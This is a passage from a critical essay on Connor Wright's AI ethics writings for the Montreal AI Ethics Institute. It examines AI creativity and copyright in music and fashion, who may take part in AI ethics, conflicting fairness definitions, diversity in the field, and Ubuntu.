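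In the conclusion, Wright also misinterprets "supervised" as meaning that a human supervises the system. The word refers to labelled answers in the training data. A label such as "jazz" identifies the kind of recording but doesn't specify which notes a program should write.

A system trained without labels still depends on its data. Many music generators learn by guessing the next note in an existing piece and checking each guess against the note the composer wrote. A system trained this way can even learn a song well enough to reproduce it.

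Wright's fashion summary has another example, design systems that use generative adversarial networks. In these networks, one program generates images and a second classifies images as real or generated. The first improves by making images that the second misclassifies as real. This training pushes the first program towards images that resemble the data, which is what Wright objects to in fashion. Yet the basic version needs no labels, so by the reasoning in the music summary it should be a promising route to creativity.

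Go offers stronger evidence about originality. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee used supervised learning to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Lee said its moves taught him new methods. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess from the rules and self-play alone. PwC quotes the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov as saying that AlphaZero had found things people did not know about the game.

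Both programs found something new, though only one started from human examples. Both could try moves that no one had shown them and learn from whether they won, a method called reinforcement learning. The comparison with music is limited because music has no equivalent of winning, but it suggests that originality depends more on the chance to experiment and get feedback than on whether the data has labels.

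By the time he wrote about fashion, Wright had replaced the contrast between the two kinds of learning with the question of whether a design differs from those in the training data. This is a better test because people can check it, but it is too easy to pass, since a random string of notes differs from every known song. It may also be unfair to AI, because Wright accepts that human designers borrow so much that their work barely counts as original. If they are not ruled out for borrowing, a program should not be ruled out just because it depends on data. Wright suggests that AI misses the context in which a piece is made, which could distinguish it from human designers, but he does not develop the point.

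### Härkönen's case for protection

*Fashion Piracy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) focuses on what happens if AI's designs have no copyright, more than on whether AI deserves it. Härkönen explains that it is already hard for clothes to qualify as original, because their function partly determines their shape. This makes it easier for fast-fashion companies to sell cheap copies of other people's designs. Designs generated by AI without enough human input would usually have no protection at all, so they would be even easier to copy.

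Härkönen thinks this would harm the environment. She cites a 2017 Ellen MacArthur Foundation figure that textile production emits more greenhouse gases than international flights and shipping combined. Earlier legal scholars had argued that copying keeps fashion changing, because people want something new once a style is common. Härkönen accepts that copying speeds up the cycle but considers this a reason to discourage it.

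She therefore concludes that copyright should cover AI-generated designs. One option is to treat the user who starts the process as the author. Another is a dual system, with one kind of protection for human creativity and another for investment in machine-made work.

Wright mentions neither the environmental argument nor the proposals. He agrees that fashion depends on imitation, but uses this only to explain why infringement is hard to define. He says that AI designs may not be original enough to protect, but omits that Härkönen wanted the law to protect them.

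However, her proposal might encourage the overproduction she wants to reduce, because a fast-fashion company could use AI to generate thousands of designs and claim rights in all of them. Her argument works best if the companies that copy designs are mostly different from those that generate them.

In *Fashion and Copyright* (2021), the doctoral thesis that includes the article, Härkönen adds that some copying does no harm and that exceptions for private copying may even help sustainability. Her later chapter, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Fashion Sector* (2025), is about the threat that AI poses to human designers, because it is cheap and, unlike them, has no rights in what it makes.

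### Who owns AI-generated work

Wright says it is hard to decide who owns AI-generated music because designers, data scientists and companies all contribute. He finds the question easier when AI is only a tool, and cites the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 as an example of the normal rules. He says the Act treats whoever does what is necessary to create the work as its author.

This is close to the wording of section 9(3), but that section is a special rule for computer-generated works, which the Act defines as works with no human author. Under that rule, the author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation. A composer who uses AI as a tool is the author under the ordinary rule. Wright has applied the special rule to such composers and missed that UK law offers an answer for works with no human author.

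He makes a similar mistake with library music, the stock music used in adverts and corporate videos. He gives it as an example of AI as a tool, but Koempel describes it as the main use of AI-generated music.

Section 9(3) still doesn't settle whether the person who made the arrangements is the developer or the user who typed the prompt. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court decided that it was the designer of a video game, not the player. A work must also be original, and courts now look for an author's own creative choices, which are hard to find in a work without a human author. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the UK government proposed removing the section 9(3) rule unless there was evidence that it was useful.

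The US has no equivalent rule. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work's author must be human. Computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of an image. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that prompts alone generally do not give a user enough control to count as the author. People can still own what they add, such as their edits or a creative arrangement of AI-generated material.

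These rules undermine the link Wright makes between creativity and copyright. He assumes that an AI system would merit protection if it became original enough. But in the US, even a brilliant song has no copyright if a machine is its only author. In the UK, section 9(3) gives the rights to a person, however creative the machine is.

Wright also conflates originality with infringement when he asks whether AI can make a design different enough from its training data. A design can be different enough to avoid infringing anyone's rights and still have no protection of its own, because no human created it. Conversely, a designer who adds original details to someone else's protected dress can still infringe its copyright.

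Most fashion brands that use AI have human designers working with it, so the practical question is often how much those designers contributed. In *Generative AI in fashion design creation*, Niyompatama and Lapatoura (2025) examine when using AI can cause a design to lose its originality under UK and EU law. They distinguish AI-assisted designs from purely AI-generated ones, much as Wright distinguishes tools from authors. Designers may therefore benefit from keeping sketches and drafts that show which choices were their own.

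## Who should take part in AI ethics

Wright gives his fullest account of the field in his introduction to "Analysis of the AI Ecosystem", the second chapter of the volume that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in early 2022. He argues that AI ethics depends on other disciplines, on company staff at every level and on the public, and that companies should treat it as standard practice rather than something to tick off a list. He writes that no one-sentence answer to what AI ethics involves could leave out "interdisciplinarity".

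Many of his points come from papers he summarised for the same volume. He signed 15 of its 47 research summaries, more than anyone else, including six of the ten in the last chapter. He also wrote up three of the institute's events there. The table of his signed pieces includes ten of the 15 summaries. Adding the other five and the three event write-ups raises his known total for the series from 21 pieces to 29.

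### Looking past the broken part

Wright warns against the "broken part fallacy", the belief that fixing one faulty part will solve a problem the whole system caused. He takes the term from Dave Lauer's paper *You cannot have AI ethics without ethics*. Suppose a hiring program gives women low scores. Engineers could remove the feature that seems responsible, but the scores may stay low if the program learned from managers who rarely hired women. Under Lauer's approach, the company would also ask how the program passed its checks and what incentives people had to release it.

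Lauer's example is Facebook, which controls what appears on its platform but is not legally responsible for much of it. Wright concludes that an ethics programme there would not do well unless the company also accepted responsibility.

When the whole system is blamed, nobody in particular may have to answer for the harm. Another of Wright's summaries, on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests a partial remedy. The draft divides work on bias into pre-design, design and development, and deployment. Wright likes these stages partly because they make it easier to tell who is responsible. He also highlights "cultural effective challenge", in which a company encourages its developers to question the work as they go.

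In his introduction, Wright similarly argues for open communication between leaders and the staff closest to a product. Those staff can report honestly on how it performs and should be able to explain why they are building it. He does not discuss what should happen if leaders listen but change nothing.

### The power to say no

Wright writes that an ethicist may be the only person to oppose a profitable product, and may have to oppose it again after launch. He draws on Olivia Gambelin's paper *Brave*, which treats courage as essential to the job. Wright agrees and adds that a company should have several ethicists spread across its teams.

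Courage helps an ethicist object to a product, but to stop its launch they would also need to see it early, have the authority to block it, and be safe from dismissal for doing so. Wright's introduction mentions none of these three conditions. Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, the subject of the essay that opened Volume 3, shows why job security matters.

Wright summarises Kathy Baxter's maturity model, in which a company starts with employees who raise concerns informally, then sets up an ethics team with executive support, then trains staff and manages risks. In the last stage, a product must meet ethical thresholds before launch. Baxter also thinks companies should not penalise the team for finding risks or judge it by revenue. But the executives who agree to a threshold can usually lower it, so the model works best if someone outside the company can check that they haven't.

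Commercial incentives make this harder. Wright summarised a survey by Lee Rainie, Janna Anderson and Emily Vogels, in which 68% of experts doubted that most AI systems would follow principles focused on the public good by 2030. Some of them thought companies gain nothing from making AI ethical.

Wright gives Facebook and IBM as examples of saying no after deployment, since both gave up facial recognition products. Neither example shows that an ethicist persuaded the company. Facebook closed its system in 2021, the year a US judge approved a $650 million settlement over its use of people's faces. IBM gave up its products in June 2020, during protests against racism and police violence.

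Elsewhere in the volume, Jonas Schuett summarises a paper he wrote with Peter Cihon and Seth Baum on who can influence AI companies. They credit research by non-profits, activism by workers and investors, and the 2020 protests with changing several companies' policies on facial recognition. They also describe how Google left Project Maven, a US military project to classify drone video, after employees leaked details of it and then signed an open letter against it. The employees had power because many of them acted together and the press was watching, advantages that a lone ethicist in a meeting rarely has.

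### The public as authors

Wright wants the public to become "authors of the AI story", an idea from a TEDxYouth talk he gave in November 2020. He argues that the people directing AI cannot know everyone's experience, so others should contribute theirs, whatever their qualifications. His example is the institute's 2021 Learning Community, but it included experts on minorities, disability and gender, so it is better evidence for mixing kinds of expertise than for involving people without any.

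Wright also summarised a survey by Keeley Crockett and colleagues that compared the views of the general public with those of computer science students. The two groups often agreed, but the students were more willing to trust a driverless car that had passed a "digital MOT", modelled on Britain's annual vehicle test, and cared less about whether AI systems could explain their decisions. If developers think like these students, they may undervalue explanations unless they ask other people.

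In his summary of a paper by Isabella Seeber and colleagues on AI as a teammate, Wright says he would not want an AI teammate in the effort to end world hunger, because it can never feel hungry. By that standard, most human experts would also be poor teammates, so his point is a better reason to include people who have gone hungry than to exclude AI.

In his summary of a paper on national AI strategies by Gianluigi Viscusi and colleagues, Wright notes that "inclusion" can mean helping to design a system or just hearing occasionally about changes to it. He does not say which he means for the public. To have real influence, people would need to know about a system before an organisation adopts it, and have a vote on its use or a right to challenge its decisions. Many would also need to be paid for their time.

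The chapter Wright introduces discusses this problem directly. Ravit Dotan summarises a review by Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman, who found concrete ethics tools in 39 of the 169 documents they collected. Developers typically used the tools and decision-makers used the results, while marginalised groups and the people using the AI systems took little part. Nearly all the tools were for internal use only. Ayling and Chapman warn of "participation washing", where an organisation can say it involved people without giving them influence. They recommend talking about power as well as participation, but Wright does not address this.

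He pays more attention to differences in power between countries. In his write-up of an event on AI in different national contexts, he observes that a government's ability to make its own rules depends on its resources. Without local rules, he writes, "someone else ends up designing your AI for you". The same could be said of people within a country who have no part in making its rules.

Wright's write-up of an event on climate change includes a possible example of public influence. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a data-driven district in Toronto, and Wright says worries about data were key in stalling it, though the company blamed economic uncertainty when it withdrew in May 2020.

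Participation would not settle every question, because people disagree. At an event with the software company Salesforce, some participants objected to voice assistants recording what happens at home, while others thought the recordings could be evidence of gender-based violence. A company that consults both groups still has to decide whether to record, or let someone else decide.

Wright criticises a paper on trustworthy AI by Sonali Jain and colleagues because it assumes that human intervention helps but doesn't explore how. His own case for public participation has the same weakness.

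### Explaining AI to newcomers

"Welcome to AI" is Wright's written version of a talk to the Montreal Integrity Network. Gupta recommended that newcomers to the field start Volume 6 with it, so its mistakes matter more than they would in a piece for specialists.

Wright's main error is his claim that deep learning uses unlabelled data, which confuses labels with features. A feature is a property of the data, such as the whiskers in a photograph. In many older kinds of machine learning, people choose the features, while a deep learning system learns them from the data. Wright explains this difference correctly, but a system that learns to recognise cats usually still trains on photographs that people have labelled to show which ones contain cats.

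His other example is a system that finds the world's most popular Krispy Kreme doughnut. If the data include sales figures, as he suggests, a spreadsheet would be enough to find it.

Wright is more convincing on chatbots. He says they can answer customers at any hour, but should cope with slang and typing errors, pass difficult conversations to a person quickly, and sound natural without being mistaken for a human. A study by Sara Kiesler and colleagues, which he summarised for the last chapter, suggests that a human-like presence has mixed effects. People engaged more with a physical robot than with a software agent and rated it more trustworthy, but told it less about their health.

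Wright describes how the hotel company Hilton used software to schedule interviews for call-centre jobs. Scheduling is one of the safer uses of software in hiring, since a program that scores or rejects applicants can do much more harm.

Wright says that a facial recognition system trained only on white men's faces could accurately identify only white men. In practice, such a system is usually less accurate for other groups but still identifies some people in them correctly. He adds that people may behave differently when they know they are on camera, and mentions the tracking of protesters in Myanmar.

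He names three laws. California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act restricts bots that pose as people to influence a sale or a vote. An Illinois law requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. The third is the Civil Rights Act, which he says prevents discrimination by age, race and marital status. The employment rules in the 1964 US act cover race but not age or marital status. A separate federal law protects older workers.

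### Definitions of fairness that conflict

Wright defines fairness as outputs that are "uncorrelated" with characteristics such as gender or race. He then lists other common approaches, including equal rates of false positives and false negatives across groups, without mentioning that they can conflict with his definition.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. The table compares a program that makes no mistakes with one that selects the same number from each group.

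| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Faultless program** | | |
| Selected | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified but rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Unqualified but selected | 0 | 0 |
| **Equal numbers** | | |
| Selected | 35 | 35 |
| Qualified but rejected | 15 | 0 |
| Unqualified but selected | 0 | 15 |

The faultless program has equal error rates, but its outputs correlate with group, so it fails Wright's definition. The second program meets the definition but rejects 30% of the qualified people in group A and none in group B.

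A cleverer program would not solve this. Let *t* be the share of qualified people it selects and *f* the share of unqualified people it selects. Equal error rates mean that *t* and *f* are the same in both groups. The program then selects 0.5*t* + 0.5*f* of group A and 0.2*t* + 0.8*f* of group B, a difference of

0.3(*t* − *f*).

This is zero only if *t* = *f*, meaning the program selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

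The faultless program is also unbiased under Wright's own definition of bias, which is favouring or penalising groups for invalid reasons. His two definitions therefore conflict on this program. He also describes "worst group error" as the number of mistakes on the least represented group. The term normally means the highest error rate of any group, which need not be the smallest group's.

Summaries in the series show that fairness has several definitions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* includes Gupta's summary of *Fairness Definitions Explained*, by Sahil Verma and Julia Rubin. In Volume 6, Anne Boily summarises a study by Michael Madaio and colleagues, who designed a fairness checklist with 48 AI practitioners and concluded that no single definition suits every use.

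The choice depends partly on why fewer people in group B are qualified. If they had worse schools or less time to study, the faultless program would pass that disadvantage on. Whether an employer should make up for it is a question of values, and applicants have as much right to be heard on it as engineers.

### Who gets into the field

In his summary of Devin Guillory's *Combating Anti-Blackness in the AI Community*, Wright describes three barriers to Black people entering the field. They may have less access to computers and less free time, they may know fewer people who can refer them for jobs, and they may score lower on admissions tests such as the SAT, which disadvantage Black students. Guillory wants universities to learn from people who have experienced discrimination and to recruit from a wider range of institutions. He also wants researchers to look at whom they mentor and work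 with.

Wright supports admitting students with different kinds of applications, and describes this as "taking risks". But if the usual measures underrate some applicants, admitting them corrects a mistake and may be no riskier than relying on test scores.

Wright contradicts this summary in another he wrote for the same volume, about Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's paper on strategic assets. Ding and Dafoe judge how strategic a good is by its importance, its wider effects and how far a rival country can share in those effects. A good can be strategic because newcomers find it hard to produce. Wright says AI has no high barriers to entry, and that people often overlook this. But when writing about Guillory's paper, he said that AI often requires a lot of computing power, which not everyone has. Using an existing AI tool is easy enough, but training a large model or getting a research job is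 much harder.

Education is one way to bring people into AI ethics. For Volume 3, Wright summarised work by Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei, who recommend using science fiction to teach students the subject. By 2022 he thought scenario analysis and real cases were the best methods, because they ground it in "the here and now". But a story can also serve as a scenario, and it can deal with harms that have not happened yet. Wright gives no evidence that one method works better than another.

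### Ubuntu and social harmony

Wright names Ubuntu and AI as his main interest, but his only signed summary devoted to Ubuntu covers a talk on moral philosophy by Thaddeus Metz. In Volume 6, he mentions a "previous research summary" on Ubuntu, which may be the Metz summary rather than the unsigned summary of Sabelo Mhlambi's paper in Volume 2.

Metz starts from the saying that "a person is a person through other persons". He holds that an act is wrong if it fails to honour people's capacity for communal relationships, which combine a sense of togetherness with care for one another's quality of life. He considers extreme poverty unjust because it leaves people with nothing to give to others, whereas a utilitarian would object to the harm it does them and a Kantian to their loss of freedom. If you could save only your mother or a young stranger, Metz would favour your mother because of your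 long relationship with her.

Metz also links Ubuntu to consensus, in which everyone talks until they agree and no majority overrules a minority. Each person could then hold up a decision, which would give the public the kind of power that Wright's introduction leaves out, but a powerful company could also block a rule that everyone else wanted. Wright does not apply consensus to AI, and says only that Ubuntu is a welcome alternative to Western habits of thought.

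Wright summarizes Naho Kitano's paper on Japanese robotics, which describes a tradition in which tools have spirits and people take broken ones to a temple instead of throwing them away. Kitano connects this tradition with *rinri*, an ethics of harmonious relationships. Wright links it to Ubuntu and suggests that people should use technology with respect and for the good of their community.

Harmony can also make it harder to object. Wright illustrates *rinri* with the case of Shosei Koda, a traveller whom militants in Iraq took hostage and killed in 2004. Wright says "Mr. Koda" apologised for the trouble his trip caused, but it was his family who apologised. A community that expects an apology from a bereaved family may not be kind to a lone ethicist who opposes a popular product. Wright praises both social harmony and the courage to dissent, but does not discuss how to reconcile them.

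### The community focus of Volume 7

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7*, published in November 2025, is about community-centred approaches to AI. The institute lists Wright, by then its director of partnerships, among the editors. Two other editors, Renjie Butalid and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, also appear among the contributors under the institute's name. Wright does not, so he probably signed no article. The choice of theme and authors is therefore evidence of the editors' views as a group, but only weak evidence of his own.

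The volume has the mix of disciplines he called for in 2022. Its more than 45 contributors include lawyers, philosophers, public officials and charity workers, and Baxter is among them again. Several contributors come from outside universities and technology companies. Anna Sikorski and Kent Sikstrom work for ACTRA, a Canadian performers' union. Denise Williams, a member of the Cowichan Tribes, used to run the First Nations Technology Council. Amanda Silvera is a voice actor who campaigns for people's rights over their voices and other biometric data.

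Some of these contributors represent groups with power of their own. ACTRA negotiates collective agreements, which can bind an employer, unlike an individual's account of their experience. Tariq Khan leads AI projects at Camden council in London, and so has a direct say in how a public body uses the technology. In 2022, Wright mostly imagined individuals bringing their perspectives to the people who build AI.

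Several contributors also study the problem he left open. Renée Sieber works on public participation in AI, and Blair Attard-Frost on power and justice in how societies govern it. But many of the contributors are academics or consultants, and writing a chapter doesn't give someone a say over a system. A union agreement may give a performer that say, but a freelance voice actor without one still depends on the law or the company's goodwill.
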